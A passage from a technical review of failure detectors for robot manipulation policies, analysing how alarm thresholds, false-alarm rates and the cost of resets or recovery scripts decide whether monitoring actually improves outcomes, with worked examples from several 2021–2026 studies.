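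They compared this score with Diff-DAgger, a detector that adds noise to the policy's chosen action and measures how badly the policy predicts the way back. The rollouts came from LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. They used 1,203 rollouts to set the thresholds and the remaining 90% for testing. With false alarms limited to about 10% in the calibration data, the test results were:

| Detector | Policy | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
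|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | $\pi_0$ | 0.843 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| Diff-DAgger | $\pi_0$ with EqC | 0.889 | 72.8% | 8.8% |
| EqC | $\pi_0$ with EqC | 0.924 | 77.9% | 8.5% |

Comparing the second and third rows is fairer because they use the same policy. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test with thresholds that maximise Youden's $J$, and required between 3 and 13 consecutive warnings. They report that EqC had the best overall balance of detection, false alarms and accuracy in most of these settings under both rules.

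However, the alarm rates did change. EqC detected 78.9% of failures with the limit on false alarms and 13 consecutive warnings, and 87.5% with Youden's $J$ and 12 warnings. The accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues report imply a false-alarm rate of about 9% in the first case and at least 14% in the second. For a policy that fails 10% of the time, the intervention rates would be about 16% and at least 21%, respectively.

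In Römer and colleagues' FIPER tests, requiring both warnings gave a higher balanced accuracy than requiring one, with either kind of threshold. But the difference was 5 percentage points with the constant threshold and 25 with the per-step threshold. A paper that reported only one kind of threshold would rank the two rules correctly but could mislead readers about how much they differ.

Changing the threshold can also reverse a ranking of decoders. In the GUARDIAN sweep, EEGNet has the highest safety rate of the four decoders at a threshold of 0.1 and the lowest at 0.9. At 0.1 the robot never halts, so the most accurate decoder scores highest. At 0.9 it halts in more than 80% of trials, and decoders that are usually wrong score higher. A ranking therefore needs testing at several thresholds, with a metric that also penalises unnecessary interventions.

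### When the robot learns from the interventions

In interactive imitation learning, the supervisor's corrections become training data, so the threshold affects the next version of the policy as well as the current intervention rate.

Suppose a team using the invented detector from the start of this section can collect 68 corrections, one per alarm. At the high threshold, the team needs about 1,000 rollouts, and 50 of the corrections come from rollouts that would have failed. At the low threshold, it needs only about 186 rollouts, but only 18 of the corrections come from rollouts that would have failed. The robot may still learn something from the other 50, for example if it was close to failing. But the two data sets would be quite different, even though the policy and the number of corrections were the same.

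Intervention results also depend on the threshold for returning control to the robot. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a predecessor of ThriftyDAgger, is an early study of this threshold. It builds on SafeDAgger, which calls the supervisor when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's. SafeDAgger returns control as soon as the predicted difference falls below the same threshold. LazyDAgger waits until the difference between the robot's proposed action and the supervisor's actual action falls below a second, lower threshold.

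LazyDAgger adds a state to its training data only when the supervisor has control. A lower return threshold keeps the supervisor in control for longer, so the data contain more of each recovery. Hoque and colleagues tested LazyDAgger on three simulated locomotion tasks, with a trained agent as the supervisor, and found that it needed 60% fewer changes of control than SafeDAgger on average. LazyDAgger also added random noise to the supervisor's actions to reach more varied states, so the thresholds may not account for all of its improvement in performance.

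Fewer changes of control don't always mean less work. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, LazyDAgger switched control less often than SafeDAgger but required more supervisor actions. Hoque and colleagues therefore calculate the switching time above which LazyDAgger is less work. If $C$ is the number of changes of control in either direction and $H$ the number of supervisor actions, this time is

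$$L^* = \frac{H_{\text{Lazy}} - H_{\text{Safe}}}{C_{\text{Safe}} - C_{\text{Lazy}}}.$$

For example, ten two-action interventions involve 20 changes of control and 20 actions, while two 18-action interventions involve 4 changes and 36 actions. The longer interventions are less work if a change of control takes longer than an action.

The adaptive intervention mechanism of Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), the robot-gated driving method from the first section, learns a score that should fall as the car's actions get closer to the expert's. A fixed threshold would therefore trigger fewer interventions as the car improved. A threshold set at the top 5% of the latest scores falls with them, so the intervention rate can stay constant during training even while the car is still learning.

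Zhang and colleagues tested how much the trigger for intervention affects learning on a real two-armed robot. The EqC detector triggered help in one group, and a skilled human operator decided when to step in for the other. Both groups started with the same policy and had the same budget for data and training. After 30 corrective episodes of block stacking, the policy trained with detector-triggered help succeeded in 96.7% of trials, and the policy trained with operator-timed help succeeded in 58.3%. For garment folding, the figures were 98.3% and 55.0% after 12 episodes. Each figure is an average over three runs of 20 trials.

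When the robot is corrected can evidently make a large difference to what it learns, at least on these two tasks. Zhang and colleagues kept the detector's threshold at 0.2 throughout, so we don't know how much the results would have changed at 0.1 or 0.3.

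## When does acting on an alarm improve the outcome?

In the multi-robot test of CARE, constant overrides left the robots with fewer successes than no overrides at all, while occasional ones gave them more. An intervention raises the success rate only if it rescues more failing rollouts than it spoils good ones. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turn this into a condition that an engineer can check with a small pilot. Let $p$ be the failure prevalence, $r$ the share of failing rollouts that the intervention turns into successes, and $b$ the share of successful rollouts that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

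$$p\,r - (1-p)\,b,$$

which is positive when $p > b/(r+b)$. Both $r$ and $b$ depend on the detector and the response together.

Vasudev and colleagues tested the condition on AI agents built on language models, using a second model to predict failure and trigger the intervention. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures, so they could help only if the failure rate exceeded 0.56/(0.56 + 0.12), or 82%. The agent's failure rate was above that threshold, and on the full set of 202 tasks the best intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. On question-answering tasks, three agents failed only 30 to 43% of the time, and none did better with interventions. One agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% even with the best intervention, although the failure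 predictor had an AUROC of 0.94 across the agents.

Measuring $r$ and $b$ requires knowing how each rollout would have ended without the intervention, which can't be learned from counting alarms. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) covers 30,000 simulated rollouts with a recovery method for VLA models switched on, and only 29 failed without triggering it. As the paper acknowledges, this shows that the detector misses few failures, but not how often the intervention was necessary.

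### Replaying the same moment

In a simulator, an experimenter can return to the moment of the alarm and try something else. In the RESCUE experiments, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran 1,562 ordinary rollouts with OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, saving the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps. They then ran 128,340 branches, each restarted from a saved state. In some branches, the policy continued. In others, the robot first went through a fixed recovery script: it held still, lowered the arm and opened the gripper if the last gripper command called for it, and pulled back. The script took 20 or 30 steps, after which the policy resumed. Each branch had only the time left in the original 220 steps.

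Small random changes to the arm movements made the branches differ. A saved state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success, the lower quartile of a Bayesian posterior, reached 50%. In effect, this required at least three successes in four branches, or ten in 16 if the first four were inconclusive. The last recoverable state in a rollout is its recoverability horizon, and an alarm after that point comes too late for the response being tested.

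The method depends on restoring each state exactly. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states with the original random seeds, and every replay reproduced the recorded movement. They also reanalyzed 20 failures with 32 branches per state and found the same rollouts recoverable.

| Policy and benchmark | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
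| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with noise of 0.2, LIBERO-Spatial | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with noise of 0.3, LIBERO-Spatial | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, at least one of the two responses could recover 34 of the 66 failures, while continuing alone could recover 14. In the 13 failures that each response could recover on its own, the script also left more time to act, moving the horizon later by a median of 40 steps. The figure of 14 may overstate the policy's ability to recover, because the random changes to its movements sometimes stopped it from repeating a mistake. Without those changes, continuing recovered none of the 61 failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could replay, while the script could still recover 31.

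The same script made outcomes worse in the last two rows, where the experimenters had weakened the policy by adding noise to its actions. A policy that fails because of random disturbances can often succeed by carrying on, and the script probably wastes some of its remaining time. Whether a rollout is recoverable therefore depends on the response and the deadline as well as the robot's situation. In an earlier version of the analysis, the experimenters gave $\pi_{0.5}$ a fresh time budget after the intervention, which changed the verdict on recoverability for 29 of 55 failures.

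For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the median horizon was step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the script. The steps-since-progress detector, which counts how long the gripper has stalled, raised its alarms in failing rollouts at step 133 on average. These alarms came too late partly because the chance to recover often disappears early. Alarms at random times also came after the horizon in about 73% of recoverable failures.

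### The price of a false alarm

An alarm can still be useful after the horizon, because stopping a rollout that can no longer succeed saves time. To compare this saving with the harm from false alarms, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure both in resets. They count the robot time of a median successful rollout as 0.1 resets. For OpenVLA-OFT, that rollout takes 97 steps, so each step counts as $c = 0.1/97 = 0.00103$ resets.

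In their model, every alarm leads to a reset and a fresh attempt. A failing rollout ends in a reset anyway, so a correct alarm only brings the reset forward. If failures run for $T_{\text{fail}}$ steps and the alarm comes at step $t_{\text{hit}}$, the saving is

$$c\,(T_{\text{fail}} - t_{\text{hit}}) = 0.00103 \times (220 - 133) = 0.090 \text{ resets}.$$

A false alarm adds a reset that nobody needed and a new attempt at the task. Let $C$ be the expected cost of completing a task when nobody intervenes, including retries after failures. If the false alarm comes at step $t_{\text{false}}$ in a rollout that would have finished at step $T_{\text{false}}$, the extra cost is

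$$1 + C - c\,(T_{\text{false}} - t_{\text{false}}) = 1 + 0.297 - 0.00103 \times (116 - 61.9) = 1.241 \text{ resets}.$$

The last term is the time the robot saves by not finishing the interrupted rollout. One false alarm therefore cancels the time saved by almost 14 correct ones.

Correct alarms occur in a share $pD$ of all rollouts and false ones in $(1-p)F$, so setting total savings equal to total costs gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

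$$F^* = \frac{p\,D}{1-p} \cdot \frac{c\,(T_{\text{fail}} - t_{\text{hit}})}{1 + C - c\,(T_{\text{false}} - t_{\text{false}})}.$$

With a failure prevalence of 0.1372 and a detection rate of 0.879,

$$F^* = \frac{0.1372 \times 0.879}{0.8628} \times \frac{0.0897}{1.241} = 1.01\%.$$

The detector's realised rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 rollouts, it would stop about 121 failures, saving 10.8 resets, and interrupt about 63 good rollouts, losing 77.7 resets. The net loss of 66.8 resets, spread over the roughly 800 tasks completed, is 0.0835 resets per task, which matches the figure Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report. Their 95% interval is 0.029 to 0.139, or 0.023 to 0.279 when they allow for similarity between rollouts from the same base task. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the realised rate 7.04%.

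Even a detector that caught every failure at step 0 would improve the outcome only if its false-alarm rate were low. Each catch would save all 220 steps, equivalent to 0.227 resets, but a false alarm would still lose more than a whole reset. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate would be 2.78 to 3.32% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.02 to 2.39% with $\pi_{0.5}$, depending on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted rollouts would have lasted. Given these savings and losses, a nominal 5% target is too high for either policy, even if the detector meets it exactly.

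### More failures, or a cheaper response

On the two unweakened policies, no monitor had a lower estimated cost than never intervening. The excess was 0.056 to 0.070 resets per task for a score based on jerky movements, 0.024 for sampling disagreement, and 0.499 for the SAFE-style detector, which had the largest excess and the highest false-alarm rate. With OpenVLA-OFT, a rule that ignored the robot's behaviour and reset any rollout still running at step 168 had an estimated cost only 0.004 higher than never intervening.

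The SAFE-style detector did better when failures were common. With the weakened policies, it reduced resets per task in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.0431 resets per task, with a policy that failed 34% of the time. The reported interval is only 0.0006 resets wide, but each evaluation covered three base tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. But frequent failures don't guarantee an improvement. With the policy that failed 58% of the time, the steps-since-progress detector had a false-alarm rate of 9.68%, about the most a detector could have without adding resets if it caught every failure on time. This detector missed some failures and caught others late, so it added 0.261 resets per task.

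The other way to change the balance is to make the response less disruptive. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the recovery script instead of the reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. A false alarm then uses a few dozen steps and may disrupt a good rollout. Even so, on the two unweakened policies, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

They also tried setting thresholds by cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. For five of the eight combinations of monitor and response, the lowest-cost threshold on the validation rollouts was so high that the detector never alarmed in the test rollouts. The best of the other three combined the steps-since-progress monitor with the recovery script. It saved an estimated 0.006 resets per task, with an interval from a saving of 0.020 to a loss of 0.014. An engineer who gets such a result can conclude that the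 detector's alarms aren't worth acting on with the responses available.

Lowering an alarm threshold is more likely to improve the outcome when the response to an alarm is less disruptive. In the Backtrack results, 135 of 2,772 held-out rollouts of $\pi_{0.5}$ failed. One threshold detected 80% of the failures with 2.0% false alarms, and a lower one detected 96% with 6.1%. The lower threshold catches about 22 more failures but interrupts about 108 more good rollouts, or about five for each extra failure. If backtracking rescues half of the extra failures, the lower threshold is worth using only if one rescue outweighs about ten unnecessary interruptions. That may well be true when the response is a brief backward movement, but it is unlikely when the response is a reset.

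Recovering from failures may be harder than predicting them. *Body and Soul* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to check a robot policy's progress, identifies recovery as the bottleneck. It also cites work by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a VLA model's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved success. *CheckVLA* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a monitor that rewrites the robot's upcoming actions instead of resetting. In simulated rollouts with disturbances, the robot succeeded 47.6% of the time, the harm rate was 2.8%, and running time was 1.18 times the baseline. Reporting harm separately is useful because a good overall success rate can hide rollouts that failed because of the monitor.

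### When a failure breaks something

The RESCUE figures come from simulation, and every failure was a timeout in which the robot did no damage. Stopping early saves the most time on timeouts, because other failures can end a rollout sooner. But the figures don't measure whether stopping prevents collisions or broken objects, which is the main reason to stop many real robots.

The weights given to time and resets are also assumptions, but the conclusion holds under large changes in the weight on time. If a successful rollout counts as 0.5 resets instead of 0.1, the steps-since-progress detector with OpenVLA-OFT still adds the equivalent of 0.055 resets per task. Extending the formula further puts the break-even point where a reset counts about 80% as much as a median successful rollout. The model also assumes that the attempt after a reset is a random new task. If the robot instead repeats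 the same task and succeeds, a false alarm does slightly less harm, but the break-even rate rises only to about 1.2%.

Damage has a much larger effect. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues do not include it, so the following calculation uses their published inputs but is not one of their results. Let $H$ be the damage, measured in resets, that a failure causes unless the monitor stops it. Each correct alarm then saves both time and damage, for a total of $c\,(T_{\text{fail}} - t_{\text{hit}}) + H$.

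The cost of a false alarm also rises, because the new attempt may fail and do damage. Without intervention, a policy has $p/(1-p)$ failures for each completed task, so $C$ increases by $pH/(1-p)$. The break-even rate becomes

$$F^*(H) = \frac{p\,D}{1-p} \cdot \frac{c\,(T_{\text{fail}} - t_{\text{hit}}) + H}{1 + C + \dfrac{p}{1-p}H - c\,(T_{\text{false}} - t_{\text{false}})}.$$

With the OpenVLA-OFT figures, this is

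$$F^*(H) = \frac{0.1398\,(0.0897 + H)}{1.2414 + 0.1590\,H}.$$

For $H = 1$, the numerator is 0.1523 and the denominator 1.4004, which gives 10.9%. To find where the verdict flips, one sets $F^*(H)$ equal to the realised 7.25% and solves for $H$:

$$0.0125 + 0.1398\,H = 0.0900 + 0.0115\,H, \qquad H \approx 0.60.$$

| Damage per failure, in resets | Break-even false-alarm rate | Change in cost per completed task at 7.25% false alarms |
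|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | +0.084 |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | +0.049 |
| 0.6 | 7.2% | about 0 |
| 1 | 10.9% | −0.055 |
| 2 | 18.7% | −0.193 |

If a reset takes a technician five minutes, the monitor becomes worthwhile when the average failure does damage equivalent to about three minutes of the technician's time. For $\pi_{0.5}$, whose monitor detected only 52% of failures, the damage must be equivalent to about 1.4 resets, or seven minutes.

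The calculation assumes that the alarm comes before the damage. A glass breaks when it hits the floor, so an alarm at step 133 may come much too late. If the monitor prevents the damage in only half of the failures it detects, the break-even point for OpenVLA-OFT rises from 0.6 resets to about 1.3. The calculation also assumes that resetting is harmless, which it may not be if the robot is holding something fragile or hot.

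### The person who answers the alarm

An automatic reset follows every alarm, but a person may check first, respond slowly or ignore the alarm. How people respond depends partly on the detector's past errors. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who did two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials, each lasting 30 seconds.

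One group worked without an alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded in a normal trial but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Both imperfect alarms were therefore correct in 48 of the 80 trials. The participants knew which kind of error to expect.

| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
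|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time after a correct alarm | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Response time for all faults | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Ability to tell faults from normal trials ($d'$, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The group with many false alarms took more than four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as the group with many misses, and was slower and less accurate than the group with no alarm. These participants still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, and Dixon and colleagues infer from the delay that they checked the gauge first. Their joystick control was worse than with the perfect alarm even when the alarm was silent, so the false alarms also seem to have made them trust the alarm's silence less. Misses led people to watch the gauge themselves, and they caught nearly all the faults the alarm missed.

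The groups had only about eight people each, and a gauge is easier to judge than a robot's movements. But the third group's share of false alarms, 32 of 72 (44%), was not extreme. The share was about 34% for the steps-since-progress detector with OpenVLA-OFT, and it can exceed 90% for a policy that rarely fails.

Checking does help, since the participants accepted only 35% of the false alarms. If an operator treated the steps-since-progress alarms the same way, about 2.5% of good rollouts would end in an unnecessary reset instead of 7.25%. The operator would also reject some correct alarms, which would lower the break-even rate to about 0.94%. On these rough figures, using the monitor would still be worse than not using it if damage costs are left out, even before counting the operator's time.

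Later evidence on false alarms and misses is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings about road hazards. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, online participants who checked a model's outputs did worse on its misses than on its other errors, and they did better when a larger share of the errors were false alarms. A miss is easy to overlook if nothing else draws attention to it, whereas the students in the gauge experiment knew to expect misses. An engineer can't assume that a higher threshold always makes the operator's job easier.

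Interruptions also affect whatever else the person is doing. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots while working on a separate concentration task. The participants performed 58% better on that task with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method.

A robot can also base its requests for help on whether help is likely to be useful. Jiang and colleagues trained a request policy on records of how much progress a robot made with and without help, and tested it on a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. Twenty people each supervised three ten-minute sessions while checking objects that the robot had detected. One session had no alerts, another used fixed alert thresholds, such as less than 4 cm of movement in 12 seconds, and the third used the learned policy to send alerts.

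| Measure (average per session) | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, people received fewer alerts and the robot explored more. The "help and progress" row doesn't prove that the help was necessary, because the robot might have recovered without it. Jiang and colleagues therefore restored 40 situations in simulation and replayed each with and without help, much as in the RESCUE experiments. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95% interval 6.5 to 9.0). The simulated helpers responded at once, which a person busy with another task often can't do.

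## Can intervention results from different robots be compared without the detector's details?

Jiang and colleagues had a simulator, so they could replay the same situations with and without help. A reader comparing two published intervention rates has only the rates. Even if both papers count interventions in the same unit, a rate of 12% could come from a policy that never fails and a detector that raises false alarms in 12% of rollouts. It could also come from a policy that fails in 12% of rollouts and a perfect detector, or from a policy that fails in half of rollouts and a detector that catches 24% of the failures and raises no false alarms.

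### Two policies, one type of detector

For two policies in the RESCUE experiments, the failure prevalence, detection rate and false-alarm rate are all known. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran the steps-since-progress detector, which counts how long the gripper has stalled, on OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, with a target of 5% false alarms for each. The share of rollouts that an alarm would stop follows from their published rates. They do not report it themselves, so the comparison below is arithmetic on their figures:

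$$A_{\text{OFT}} = 0.1372 \times 0.879 + 0.8628 \times 0.0725 = 18.3\%$$

$$A_{\pi_{0.5}} = 0.1143 \times 0.519 + 0.8857 \times 0.0704 = 12.2\%$$

The policies failed almost equally often, in 66 and 55 of 481 rollouts, and a difference of 11 failures could easily be chance. Yet someone who saw only the two intervention results would conclude that $\pi_{0.5}$ needs a third less help. Replacing the values for $\pi_{0.5}$ one at a time with those for OpenVLA-OFT shows where this gap comes from.

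| Value replaced | Intervention rate | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\pi_{0.5}$ as measured) | 12.2% | – |
| Detection rate, from 51.9% to 87.9% | 16.3% | 4.1 |
| Failure prevalence, from 11.4% to 13.7% | 18.1% | 1.9 |
| False-alarm rate, from 7.04% to 7.25% | 18.3% | 0.2 |

About two thirds of the gap arises because the detector misses more of the failures of $\pi_{0.5}$. This share depends somewhat on the order of the steps, and is 80% if the prevalence changes first. Although $\pi_{0.5}$ has the lower intervention rate, about 55 of its failures in 1,000 rollouts would trigger no alarm, compared with 17 for OpenVLA-OFT.

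These figures don't show why the detector misses more failures of one policy. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues rule out a direct comparison of the policies because the two fail under different kinds of disturbance in LIBERO-Plus. One kind might make the arm freeze, which this detector detects, while another might make it move steadily to the wrong place, which it would miss.

The detector also works slightly differently for each policy, because a chunk of actions lasts 8 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and 10 for $\pi_{0.5}$. Six stalled chunks therefore last 48 steps for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for $\pi_{0.5}$, and the gripper of $\pi_{0.5}$ has 25% more time to move the centimetre that resets the count.

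If a paper gives the detection and false-alarm rates, a reader can work back from the intervention rate to the failure prevalence:

$$p = \frac{A - F}{D - F}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Without the detector's details, the reader has to guess $D$ and $F$. If the reader assumes that $F$ equals the 5% target and that the detector catches 87.9% of failures for both policies, the formula gives failure rates of 16.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 8.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$. OpenVLA-OFT then seems to fail nearly twice as often as $\pi_{0.5}$, but the measured rates are 13.7% and 11.4%.

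Even when a paper gives both rates, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimated failure rate by about 1 point for OpenVLA-OFT and 2 points for $\pi_{0.5}$. A shift that large would make the estimate useless for a policy that fails in 1% of rollouts.

### Detectors that suit only some policies

Whether a detector works at all can depend on how the policy generates its actions. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested simple checks on the motor commands of three policies in simulation. VQ-BeT chooses movements from a learned list, Diffusion Policy gradually turns random noise into a smooth movement, and ACT produces continuous actions in chunks. The first two had to push a T-shaped block onto a target, while ACT had to pass a cube between the hands of a two-armed robot with 14 joints.

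Gupta calculated the AUROC of each check.

| Check on the motor commands | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement above the speed limit | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Jerky movement | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Frequent changes of direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Speed checks, which Gupta describes as the most common safety mechanism in deployment code, predict ACT's failures no better than guessing. ACT failed in 19 of 50 rollouts, and Gupta attributes these failures to movements that look physically normal but are wrong for the task. A speed limit can still protect people and equipment.

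Gupta concludes that speed checks don't predict failure for any of the three policies. This is too strong for VQ-BeT, because an AUROC of 0.69 from 100 rollouts is clearly above chance. The speed check's AUROC of 0.41 for Diffusion Policy isn't clearly below chance. The jerk check has the same AUROC on the same rollouts, and its 95% interval, 0.30 to 0.54, includes the chance level of 0.5.

To see what this does to intervention rates, suppose an engineer calibrates the jerk check separately for VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and hits a 5% false-alarm rate exactly in both cases. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rate is

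$$D = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 51% for VQ-BeT and 2% for Diffusion Policy. The two policies failed in 43.5% and 42% of rollouts, so the check would intervene in about 25% of VQ-BeT's rollouts and 4% of Diffusion Policy's. A reader could easily mistake this sixfold difference for a difference in reliability.

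Gupta's software, SafeContract, can also enforce the speed limit by slowing down any command that exceeds it. With the same limit and 200 rollouts per policy, it recorded 1,847 violations by VQ-BeT and 772 by Diffusion Policy. VQ-BeT therefore had 2.4 times as many of these interventions, yet the success rates were similar, at 54.5% and 57%. Without the corrections, the rates were 56.5% and 58%, so the corrections made no clear difference to success for either policy.

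Comparing VQ-BeT with Diffusion Policy is more reliable than comparing either with ACT, because VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy did the same task. ACT differs in both design and task, so either could explain its results. Gupta has not yet tested the checks on VLA models such as OpenVLA or $\pi_0$. The AUROCs also use measurements from complete rollouts, so a check with a high AUROC might still warn too late.

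### Do threshold-free scores solve the problem?

If thresholds make results hard to compare, authors could report the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. But the AUROC depends on which moments are compared, and a high value doesn't guarantee few alarms.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle while OpenVLA worked on five simulated tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 17 of 100 rollouts with the rectangle, compared with 57 of 100 with clean images. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within the failed rollouts, its AUROC was 0.972, so a step from the last 15 before a failure nearly always scored higher than an earlier step.

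They also set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in rollouts with clean images. At this threshold, the classifier raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per clean rollout. If the robot called a person at every warning, it would be unusable for most purposes.

The two results are compatible because the AUROC compares steps within failed rollouts with a covered image, while the warnings come from rollouts with clean images. A threshold at the 95th percentile also flags about 5% of steps, however well the classifier ranks them. Warnings were active only 2.63% of the time, but in a 400-step rollout that is enough for three warnings of about three steps each.

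However, the 3.32 is not a false-alarm rate, because some of the warnings may have been correct. "Clean" refers only to the images, and 43 of the 100 ordinary clean rollouts failed. Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same rollouts in which they counted the warnings, and present the result only as a calibration check. The robot also paused during each warning, which may have affected what happened next.

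The AUROC of 0.972 is probably optimistic too, because the training and test rollouts had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Even in the original test, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.352. That area is roughly the share of flagged steps that precede a failure, averaged over thresholds. It is much lower than the AUROC because few steps precede a failure.

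The choice of comparison steps can also reverse a ranking. Mahato and Ren compared the classifier with a simpler score, based on the direction in which the average activations of failed rollouts differ from those of successful ones. With the shifted images, the classifier scored higher when they used only steps from failed rollouts (0.689 against 0.635), but lower when they added steps from successful rollouts (0.725 against 0.731).

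In another test, with altered colours, all 100 rollouts succeeded. The AUROC is undefined when there are no failures to rank. For a very reliable robot, it may be undefined or depend on a handful of failures.

### Longer rollouts get higher scores

Researchers usually calculate AUROC for whole rollouts from the highest score in each one. A longer rollout has more chances to produce a high score, and failures often last longer than successes.

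Suppose a score is pure noise, drawn independently at every check. A failed rollout has $n_F$ checks and a successful one $n_S$. The highest of all these draws is equally likely to come from any check, so the failed rollout has the higher maximum with probability

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{n_F}{n_F + n_S}.$$

With OpenVLA-OFT, failures lasted 220 steps (about 27 checks) and the median success lasted 97 (about 12 checks). A detector that output pure noise would then have an AUROC of about 0.69. Doubling the time limit to 440 steps would raise that to 0.82. Two laboratories with different time limits can therefore report different AUROCs for equally good detectors.

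The effect can be much stronger for a score that tends to rise with time. The elapsed-time score from the first section had a perfect AUROC on all 18 validation sets that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried, and on all three sets of held-out tasks. When they recalculated the AUROC of the steps-since-progress detector using only an early part of each rollout, with the cut-off set for each task, it fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Some of this drop is expected, since a stalled gripper is real evidence of failure that may only appear late. But the 0.979 is a poor guide to how well the detector can warn while there is still time to act.

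### Does it help to count early alarms for more?

Some measures give more credit for earlier alarms. Römer and colleagues used one called timestep-wise accuracy to test a detector for flow-based policies, which turn noise into actions. The detector measures how much two copies of the same policy disagree. Timestep-wise accuracy gives no credit without an alarm, so they set a conformal threshold before calculating it, and a different threshold could change the result.

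Their balanced accuracy depends on the threshold in the same way. It averaged 72% for the disagreement detector and 64% for logpZO, which detects unfamiliar observations. The gap in false alarms was larger. The disagreement detector raised them in 19% of successful rollouts and logpZO in 42%. For a policy that fails in 10% of rollouts, the intervention rates would be roughly 23% and 45%.

### Good detection scores, no savings

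Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues directly tested whether the usual measures identify detectors worth acting on. They applied five detection and timing criteria to each of 15 combinations of a detector and a set of rollouts. A detector passed if its 95% interval, which allowed for similarity between rollouts of the same base task, lay entirely on the good side of a reference value such as chance. They then tested each detector's cost in the same way, for the case where every alarm leads to a reset.

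Some of the detectors were deliberately bad. A "clock" raised its alarm at a fixed step whatever the robot was doing, and a reversed version of steps-since-progress counted normal movement as a warning sign.

| Criterion | Real detectors that passed (of 15) | Clock (of 4) | Reversed detector (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC over the whole rollout | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| AUROC over an early part of the rollout | 9 | 1 | 0 |
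| AUROC before step 100 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| AUCPDT, which combines accuracy and timing | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Alarm while the rollout is still recoverable | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Lower cost than never intervening | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower cost than random alarms at the same rate | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The real detectors passed 61 of the 75 tests of detection and timing, but none of the 15 tests that compared them with never intervening. The clock passed 14 of 20 detection and timing tests, one more than the real steps-since-progress detector.

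The cost test can be passed, since a fake detector that knew each outcome in advance passed it on all four sets of rollouts. Failing it shows only that the data don't establish a saving, not that the detector does harm. The 61 and the 15 are simple tallies, because both the criteria and the rollouts overlap. The cost results don't include any damage from failures.

In the last row, the reversed detector beat random alarms on all four sets, so a comparison with random alarms alone is a weak test of a monitor.

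### What the AUROC is still good for

Within one experiment, the AUROC is a good way to choose between failure scores. The comparison is fair if every score uses the same part of the same rollouts from the same policy. A score with an AUROC near 0.5 under these conditions is unlikely to be worth calibrating.

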